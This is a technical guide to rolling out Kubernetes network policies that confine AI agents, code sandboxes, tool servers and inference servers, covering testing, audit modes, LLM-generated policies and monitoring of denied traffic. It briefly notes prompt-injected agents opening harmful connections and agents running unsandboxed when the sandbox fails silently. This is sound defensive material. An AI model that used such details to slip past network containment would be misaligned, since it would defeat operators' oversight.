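| Pod on the host network | 11 | Ordinary policies usually don't apply |

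Bitnami's chart for Apache Flink, a data-processing system, declares ports 6121, 6123 and 8081. The running container listened on 6123, 8081 and a random port, 43271, but not on 6121. A policy written from this chart would open a port that nothing listens on and block one that the application may need.

Developers disagree about what a declared port means. Some chart makers told the researchers that nobody should derive policies from declared ports, and that careful users should start from real traffic. Wikimedia derives its policies from them, and deliberately leaves out ports that only the component itself uses. So an administrator has to know which convention a chart follows.

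The developers considered label collisions the most serious fault. If two tool servers both have the label `app: tool-server`, a rule that lets one reach the customer database also lets the other reach it. Kubernetes gives no warning of this. Of the 11 security tools that Bufalino and colleagues tried, only Kubescape detected any collisions.

They also switched on the policies in the 101 charts that contained some, and looked for faulty ports that other pods could still reach:

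| Source of the charts | Charts with policies | Charts still exposed | Pods still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitnami | 48 | 3 | 14 |
| Wikimedia | 25 | 4 | 8 |
| European Environment Agency | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Prometheus Community | 5 | 3 | 32 |
| CNCF | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 18 | 67 |

Bufalino and colleagues conclude that enabling the policies failed to fix the faults in most cases. That is consistent with the European Environment Agency's results, where the number of exposed charts equals the number of faulty ones, but only 18% of all the charts remained exposed. Some of the other 83 charts may have had no faulty ports before the policies were enabled, so the policies' true success rate is unclear. The result still shows that having a policy is weak evidence of protection. Of the 67 reachable pods, 12 were reachable because their ports change at every start. Some of the others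 had strict policies but ran on the host network.

The study is limited because Bufalino and colleagues used default settings wherever they could and ran Kubernetes 1.25, which is several years old. They tested one application at a time, so they couldn't see most of the paths between applications. They may also have missed ports that open only when traffic arrives. The rows of their results add up to 290 applications instead of 287, but this hardly changes the rates.

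Administrators also cannot count on newer versions of a chart to fix such faults. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) compared early and stable versions of 73 projects and found that developers had corrected only 24% of the faults in image and network security.

### Recording what the cluster does

Cilium's Hubble component records each connection with the labels of the pods at both ends. Calico shows similar information in its Whisker console, and Red Hat uses its Advanced Cluster Security product for this on OpenShift. Hubble keeps only recent connections in memory, so an administrator should export them to storage.

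A job that runs every 30 days has a 7 in 30 chance, or 23%, of falling within a one-week recording. A five-week recording catches every monthly job, even one that runs a few days late. But a database that switches to its backup twice a year on average, at random times, has only about a 17% chance of doing so during those five weeks (1 − e^(−35/182.5)). The team should therefore trigger irregular events on purpose during the recording, for example by replacing a node, restoring a backup, renewing certificates or loading a new model.

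Comparing the recording with the connection table then gives three kinds of result:

| In the table | In the recording | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Write the rule with the observed port |
| Yes | No | Ask the owner to trigger the connection, and remove the entry if nobody can |
| No | Yes | Find out which program opened it and why before allowing it |

### Rules generated from observed traffic

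Several tools can turn a recording directly into policies. This is risky because the recording includes any attacks that happened while it was made. Suppose an intruder in an agent runtime copies data from the log store every night during the five weeks. The tool would write a rule allowing this regular connection from `agents` to `operations` on port 3100. The policies would then permit the intrusion, and an alert on forbidden connections would not report it.

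*WAPP* (2026) addresses the same problem in website firewalls that learn permitted requests from live traffic, usually without a sample known to be clean. It filters the traffic by signals such as how many sources send a request and how widely the requests are spread over time. These signals could mislead on an agent platform, because one instruction planted in a popular document can make many agents open the same harmful connection for weeks.

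Generated rules also omit any traffic that didn't occur during the recording. If the cluster restores its first backup six months later, the policies block the restore. The rules may also include ports that change at the next restart.

The connection table should therefore define what is allowed, and the recording should serve only as a prompt for people to correct the table. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a compiler to generate an agent's NetworkPolicy, sandbox settings and routing configuration from one file of declared rules. Each generated object includes a hash of that file, so a reviewer can check which version it came from. A mistake in the file still affects everything the compiler generates.

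### Policies written by language models

*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write new policies and tighten existing ones from a cluster's logs. For network policies, the system merges Hubble's records into a short summary that lists each value once. It then uses a series of prompts to have the model examine the application's configuration, analyse the traffic and write the policy. A person reviews the result before applying it.

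They scored the policies on precision, the share of the model's rules that the logs supported, and recall, the share of the needed rules that the model wrote:

| Model and task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, new policies | 0.945 | 0.926 |
| GPT-4o, tightening existing policies | 0.990 | 0.940 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new policies | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tightening existing policies | 0.889 | 0.385 |

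The sequence of prompts mattered a great deal. With a single prompt, GPT-4o's recall on new policies was only 0.706.

The nine-zone version of the example cluster needs at least 36 rule entries. At GPT-4o's error rates for new policies, a model would omit about three of them, which could easily stop the platform, and add about two unnecessary ones. For busy services, GPT-4o sometimes specified the client's port instead of the server's. Such a rule would block nearly all connections, because a client normally uses a new port for each one.

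These scores measure agreement with the logs, because Sgan Cohen and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same kind of logs that the models read. If the logs had included an intruder's connection, a rule allowing it would have counted as needed. The two test applications were demonstration shops with simulated customers, and their network records stopped changing much after about four hours. That is weak evidence for how long to record a real cluster, because simulated customers don't run month-end jobs.

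In *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, Shaikh (2026) ran a harder test on a running cluster with 36 Deployments and 31 deliberate faults. A model's repair counted only if it removed the fault and the service stayed healthy and kept its existing connections. On repairs that depended on facts about the live cluster, the models got 11.1% right when they had only a scanner's report and 78.0% right when they also had facts such as which services call each other. The gain was largest for network policies and credentials, at 95 percentage points, which makes sense because a model can't write a service's allow rules without knowing what calls it. Shaikh didn't retest KubeGuard. The list of calls covers only five minutes by default, so it can still miss rare connections.

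Ghorab and colleagues report a much higher success rate, 98.6%, for GPT-5.4 combined with a program that corrects the format of its output. They judged repairs only by whether the files were valid and scanners found no faults, so a policy that cut every connection to a service might well have passed. They acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee correct behaviour in a running cluster.

Language models are therefore useful for first drafts, if people check the drafts against the connection table and test them. The models don't need cluster access to write them. In KubeFM's *Safer Kubernetes Networking and AI Boundaries* (2026), Bufalino objects to giving a model read and write access to a cluster and prefers that it edit configuration from outside.

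### Audit and staged modes

Cilium and Calico can both evaluate a policy without blocking anything:

| Method | What it affects | How a connection that would fail appears | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cilium audit mode, whole cluster | Every pod | `AUDITED` in Hubble | Suspends policies that already protect other zones |
| Cilium audit mode, single pod | One pod | `AUDITED` in Hubble | Ends when Cilium's agent restarts |
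| Cilium's `enableDefaultDeny: false` | One policy, in one direction | Match type 4 in Hubble | Any other policy without the setting starts blocking |
| Calico staged policy | One policy | In the `policies.pending` field of the flow logs | Easy to mistake for a policy in force |

Cilium's *Creating Policies from Verdicts* advises against audit mode in production because Cilium enforces no network policy while audit mode is on. If an administrator has already closed `sandboxes`, turning on cluster-wide audit mode to test `agents` opens the sandboxes again. Setting audit mode for single pods avoids this, but the setting is lost when Cilium's agent restarts or Kubernetes replaces the pod, and Cilium then begins to enforce a policy that the team is still testing.

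For a zone-by-zone introduction, `enableDefaultDeny` is more convenient. CNCF's *Safely managing Cilium network policies in Kubernetes* (2025) notes that it needs no change to Cilium's agent. Only Cilium's own policy types have the field, so the administrator needs temporary copies of the standard policies:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-runtime-trial
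  namespace: agents
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent-runtime}
  enableDefaultDeny:
    egress: false
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": gateway
        "k8s:app": gateway
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - {port: "8443", protocol: TCP}
```

With this policy, a runtime can still connect anywhere. Hubble marks each connection that a default deny would have blocked, and the administrator can check those connections against the connection table.

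Converting between the two formats needs care because the same line can have opposite effects. In a standard NetworkPolicy, `ingress: [{}]` admits all incoming traffic, but Cilium's guide uses it in a CiliumNetworkPolicy to deny all incoming traffic. Someone who copied that line into a standard policy would open the namespace while believing they had closed it.

Cilium's audit mode covers only addresses and ports, so the first rule on HTTP requests or DNS names can block traffic without any preview. The strict DNS list in `gateway-to-bedrock` might do this. CNCF suggests starting with a rule that allows every name or request, reading the log, and then narrowing the rule. If the administrator forgets to narrow it, data can still leak through DNS.

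On Calico, the staged version of a standard policy needs only a different `apiVersion` and `kind`:

```yaml
apiVersion: projectcalico.org/v3
kind: StagedKubernetesNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: closed
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

Tigera's *Staged Kubernetes network policy* explains that Calico stores a staged policy as a Calico policy but doesn't enforce it. To enforce the rules, an administrator creates an identical ordinary policy, according to Tigera's *Stage, preview impacts, and enforce policy*. If the team forgets this step, someone who looks through the cluster's policies may find `closed` and assume that it is enforced.

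### The order of the zones

The connection table for the eight original zones leaves 26 connections that pods in the six namespaces must not be able to open. Closing the namespaces one at a time, in both directions, blocks them in this order:

| Step | Zone | Forbidden connections blocked so far | What a mistake would break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandboxes | 11 of 26 | Tasks that run code |
| 2 | Agents | 17 | All agents |
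| 3 | Inference | 22 | Every call to the organisation's own models |
| 4 | Tools | 24 | One tool, or all of them |
| 5 | Gateway | 25 | All agents, models and tools |
| 6 | Platform | 26 | Name lookups for the whole cluster |

The first two steps block 17 of the 26 forbidden connections and cover the two places where an attacker is most likely to start. They are also the easiest steps, because an agent needs only the gateway and DNS, and a sandbox opens no connections. Podala Narasimha likewise starts agent and sandbox namespaces from default deny. An administrator can close the sandboxes within days, without waiting for the five-week recording, because any existing script that then fails was using a connection it shouldn't have had.

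The gateway and platform come last because a mistake there affects everyone and each step blocks only one more forbidden connection. Their policies are still worth adding because they also limit which ports and pods each approved connection can use.

The tool servers come after the agents and sandboxes, even though they hold the most valuable credentials, because each tool server needs its own list of destinations and closing the agents and sandboxes already prevents the most likely attackers from calling the tools directly. If the tools hold especially sensitive credentials, the administrator can apply the `callers` policy early. It restricts only incoming connections, so the lists of destinations can wait until step 4.

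### Restarts and rollback

A policy can seem harmless for weeks because programs keep using connections they opened before it took effect. Many programs also contact a service only when they start, perhaps to fetch a certificate or join a cluster. The team should restart every workload in a zone soon after closing it, while the people who wrote the policies are still available. Restarting one copy at a time is safest, because if the new copy can't start, the others keep serving. An inference server may need several minutes to load its weights, so it should have a second working copy before it is restarted.

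Deleting the default deny is not enough to undo the change. Every remaining policy that selects a pod still blocks whatever it doesn't list. It is quicker and safer to add one policy that allows everything:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: emergency-open
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress: [{}]
  egress: [{}]
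```

Because NetworkPolicies are additive, this policy reopens the whole namespace, except for connections that an Admin-tier rule denies. Removing it restores the previous state exactly. An alert should fire while the policy exists so that nobody forgets it. The team should also try it once in advance, because a pipeline that restores the cluster to its recorded state may delete it within minutes.

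This rollback is wrong for `sandboxes` because it would give unreviewed code access to the whole network. If the sandbox policy causes problems, the team should stop running scripts until someone fixes the policy.

### Red Hat's dry run on a live cluster

If the network plugin has no audit mode, a team can apply the policies briefly and watch. Red Hat described this method in September 2026, after closing namespaces for a secret store, a login server, workload identities, a security product and a demonstration application. Before adding a policy to the code repository, Red Hat applies it to a live cluster, checks every connection, forces critical pods to restart, searches the logs for connection errors, then removes it.

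Such a test catches faults that the files don't show, such as a DNS rule that names port 53 instead of 5353 on OpenShift. Operators, which are programs that manage other software, also create pods and policies that appear in no file. Red Hat regards policies generated from files as proposals that still need testing with real traffic.

Red Hat also warns of a template error that silently omits policies. A Helm chart might include its policies only when a setting such as `networkPolicy.enabled` is true. According to Red Hat, the deployment tool Argo CD can pass the text `"true"` instead of the boolean `true`, so the condition fails and the policies never reach the cluster. This explanation is doubtful, because Helm normally treats any non-empty text as true, so even the text `"false"` would turn the policies on. Red Hat's remedy, comparing the setting with the text `"true"`, works in either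 case. Listing the policies in the cluster after each deployment would catch an omission whatever its cause.

To speed up this work, Red Hat built an AI agent skill, Network Policy Architect, and tried it on a namespace with the login server Keycloak and its database. The agent found that any pod in the cluster could reach the database. It wrote five policies, applied them, ran nine checks and removed the policies. All nine checks passed, but they tested only whether things still worked, so policies that blocked nothing would also have passed. The published list of checks also lacks the forced restart that Red Hat's procedure requires. The agent couldn't test one of the policies because it was for a job that runs only during deployments and had already finished.

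### The test plan

A complete test has to try the forbidden connections as well as the approved ones. Each of the six namespaces can try to contact seven destinations: the five other namespaces, the API server and the outside world. That makes 6 × 7 = 42 probes. Another six probes test connections between pods in the same namespace, shown in brackets:

| From | Agents | Sandboxes | Gateway | Tools | Inference | Platform | API server | Outside |
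|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | (fail) | fail | **open** | fail | fail | **open** | fail | fail |
| Sandboxes | fail | (fail) | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Gateway | **open** | fail | (fail) | **open** | **open** | **open** | fail | **open** |
| Tools | fail | **open** | fail | (fail) | fail | **open** | **open** | fail |
| Inference | fail | fail | fail | fail | (open) | **open** | fail | fail |
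| Platform | **open** | fail | **open** | **open** | **open** | (open) | **open** | fail |

Of the 42 probes, 16 must succeed and 26 must fail. Within zones, members of the same serving group must be able to reach each other, and the platform's pods must be able to reach its DNS server. The other four within-zone probes must fail.

Two of the 18 approved connections don't start in a pod. Testing them requires submitting a task from outside and creating an object that a checking service must inspect. In the later ten-zone design, eight zones have pods, and each probes the nine other zones. Of these 72 probes, 22 must succeed and 50 must fail. Eight more probes test connections within zones. A script can run them all in a few minutes.

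The probes should come from pods with the same labels as the real ones, since the labels decide which policies apply. But a new pod labelled `app: gateway` may also start to receive real requests, because the gateway's service selects pods by that label. Adding a temporary container to an existing pod avoids this, because it shares the pod's network address and policies:

```bash
kubectl debug -n agents runtime-0 -it --image=curlimages/curl -- \
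  curl --connect-timeout 3 http://10.0.3.17:8000/
```

Here an agent runtime tries to contact an inference server directly, which should time out.

A test between zones can still miss a rule that is too broad, so a few more probes are worthwhile:

- a wrong port on each approved connection, such as port 22 on the gateway
- the cloud metadata address and the kubelet on the pod's own node
- a lookup of an outside name from a sandbox
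- a forbidden connection in the first second of a new sandbox's life

On EKS, test pods should belong to a Deployment, because a standalone pod might connect freely and raise a false alarm.

### Why a failed probe needs a control

A probe can fail for reasons unrelated to policy. Perhaps the target has crashed, the port number is wrong, or the probe uses a name that the sandbox can't look up. If the administrator later removes the policy by mistake, the same probe still fails and the test still passes. A failure becomes evidence only when the same probe succeeds without the policy:

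| Without the policy | With the policy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The policy probably blocks the connection |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The connection is open |
| Fails | Fails | The test proves nothing about the policy |
| Fails | Succeeds | Something else changed, so repeat both |

These controls are easiest to run before any policies are introduced. The network is still flat then, so all 42 probes should succeed, and any probe that fails has a fault to correct. Once the rollout begins, operators can repeat the controls on a test cluster built from the same files, without lifting the policies on the real one.

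A test on a live cluster can use a permitted caller as a partial control. AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting Kubernetes network policies* describes a test in which two pods that differ only in their label call the same web server. The permitted pod connects, which shows that the server is running, while the other times out. Both outputs contain the server's address, which rules out a failed name lookup.

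AWS re:Post then examines the table of permitted addresses in the node's kernel. It contains the permitted pod and the node itself, but not the blocked pod. Because the sample policy lists no ports, the entries allow any port and protocol, which the two-pod test alone would not have revealed. Checking this table helps when a policy looks right but behaves wrongly, because the plugin enforces the table and not the YAML file.

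Sandboxes are the hardest to test because they have no permitted outgoing connection to serve as a control. The test script in *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces* makes one request for credentials from the metadata address, which should fail, and one for a public web page, which should succeed and show that the pod's network works. In the example cluster, the web page request must fail too, so the control has to come from the flat network or a test cluster.

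### Checking every pair without sending traffic

Before any policy reaches a cluster, a program can read the policy files and work out which connections they would allow. For each pair of pods, it applies the same egress and ingress checks as the network plugin and compares the result with the connection table. Pods with the same namespace and labels get the same result, so if a cluster's 200 pods fall into 25 kinds, the program needs to check only 25 × 25 = 625 combinations.

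This kind of analysis covers every port, which live probes can't do in reasonable time. It would catch the extra hyphen that splits a selector in two, and it can reject a faulty change before anyone merges it. It can't detect a plugin that ignores a field, a host-network pod that escapes its policy or a label an operator adds later, so analysis and live probes catch largely different mistakes.

The pipeline should run the analysis on every proposed change and the probes after every deployment. Running the probes nightly is also sensible, because some changes don't pass through the pipeline. For example, upgrading the network plugin may change how it applies a rule, and a new namespace may have no policies.

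### Alerts on denied traffic

Once the policies are in force, denied connections can trigger alerts. Cilium counts allowed and denied connections in the metric `hubble_policy_verdicts_total`, available since version 1.13. According to Grafana's *Cilium Policy Verdicts*, administrators have to enable the metric and can break it down by source and destination.

An alert for every denial would soon exhaust the people who receive it. If 1,000 scripts run each day and 5% of them try to install a library, the sandboxes alone cause at least 50 denials. Some denials deserve immediate attention, though:

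- any from the gateway, a tool server or an inference server, whose programs rarely change
- any attempt to reach the metadata address, the API server or a kubelet from an agent or sandbox
- a single pod that tries many addresses or ports within a minute

A count of zero denied connections may mean that no forbidden connections were attempted, or that enforcement or logging has stopped. A small test pod can distinguish these cases by attempting one forbidden connection every hour. The monitoring system then raises an alert if the connection succeeds or if no denial appears in the log.

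### Failures that look like success

GitLab's Duo agents can run inside CI jobs, the automated jobs that build and test software, where a program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime restricts their access to files and the network. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that if the program is missing or lacks the privileges to create a sandbox, the job by default runs without one. The agent still finishes its task, and the only sign of the problem is a warning in the job's log. GitLab's lists of permitted domains then have no effect, and the agent can contact anything that the machine running the job can reach.

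Hardening the cluster can trigger this failure. The sandbox needs permission to create certain Linux namespaces, which some secure clusters forbid, so a stricter pod setting could leave the agent less restricted. GitLab's *Security considerations* states that agents can reach only the GitLab instance by default, but this is true only if the sandbox starts.

Administrators can now select a setting that makes the job fail instead. But GitLab checks only for a command called `srt`, and a project with its own container image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab therefore also suggests a firewall or a NetworkPolicy for the job's pods. The NetworkPolicy is the better fallback because it doesn't depend on anything inside the job.

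Several other failures leave an equally reassuring picture:

| What an administrator sees | What may be wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The API server accepts the policies | The network plugin ignores them | Run a forbidden probe |
| The chart deploys without errors | A template left out the policies | List the policies in the cluster |
| A default deny exists | It is a staged policy, or audit mode is still on | Check the policy's type and Cilium's settings |
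| Every application works after the change | The policies block nothing | Run the 26 forbidden probes |
| All forbidden probes fail | The targets are down, or the probes are faulty | Run the controls |
| No alerts for a month | The metric is off | Attempt a forbidden connection |

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer who didn't build the system can use this list to decide whether to accept it:

1. Every entry in the connection table has a port, a reason and an owner who can explain it.
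2. The cluster itself, and not only the code repository, contains a default deny for every namespace that runs pods. No `emergency-open` policy is left over.
3. Audit mode is off on every node, and each staged policy has an enforced counterpart.
4. The approved probes succeed and the forbidden ones fail. For each forbidden probe, the team can produce a control that succeeded.
5. The tests include wrong ports, the metadata address, the local kubelet, outside DNS names and a newly started sandbox.
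6. The team has restarted every workload and run the rare jobs since the policies took effect.
7. A list names every host-network pod and explains why it needs that access.
8. When the reviewer disables the sandbox's isolation on a test machine, the platform refuses to run code.
9. A forbidden connection that the reviewer makes without warning reaches a person who investigates it.
10. The team has used the rollback at least once, and an alert fired while it was active.
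11. The probes run again after every deployment and every upgrade of Kubernetes or the network plugin, and a failed run blocks further changes.
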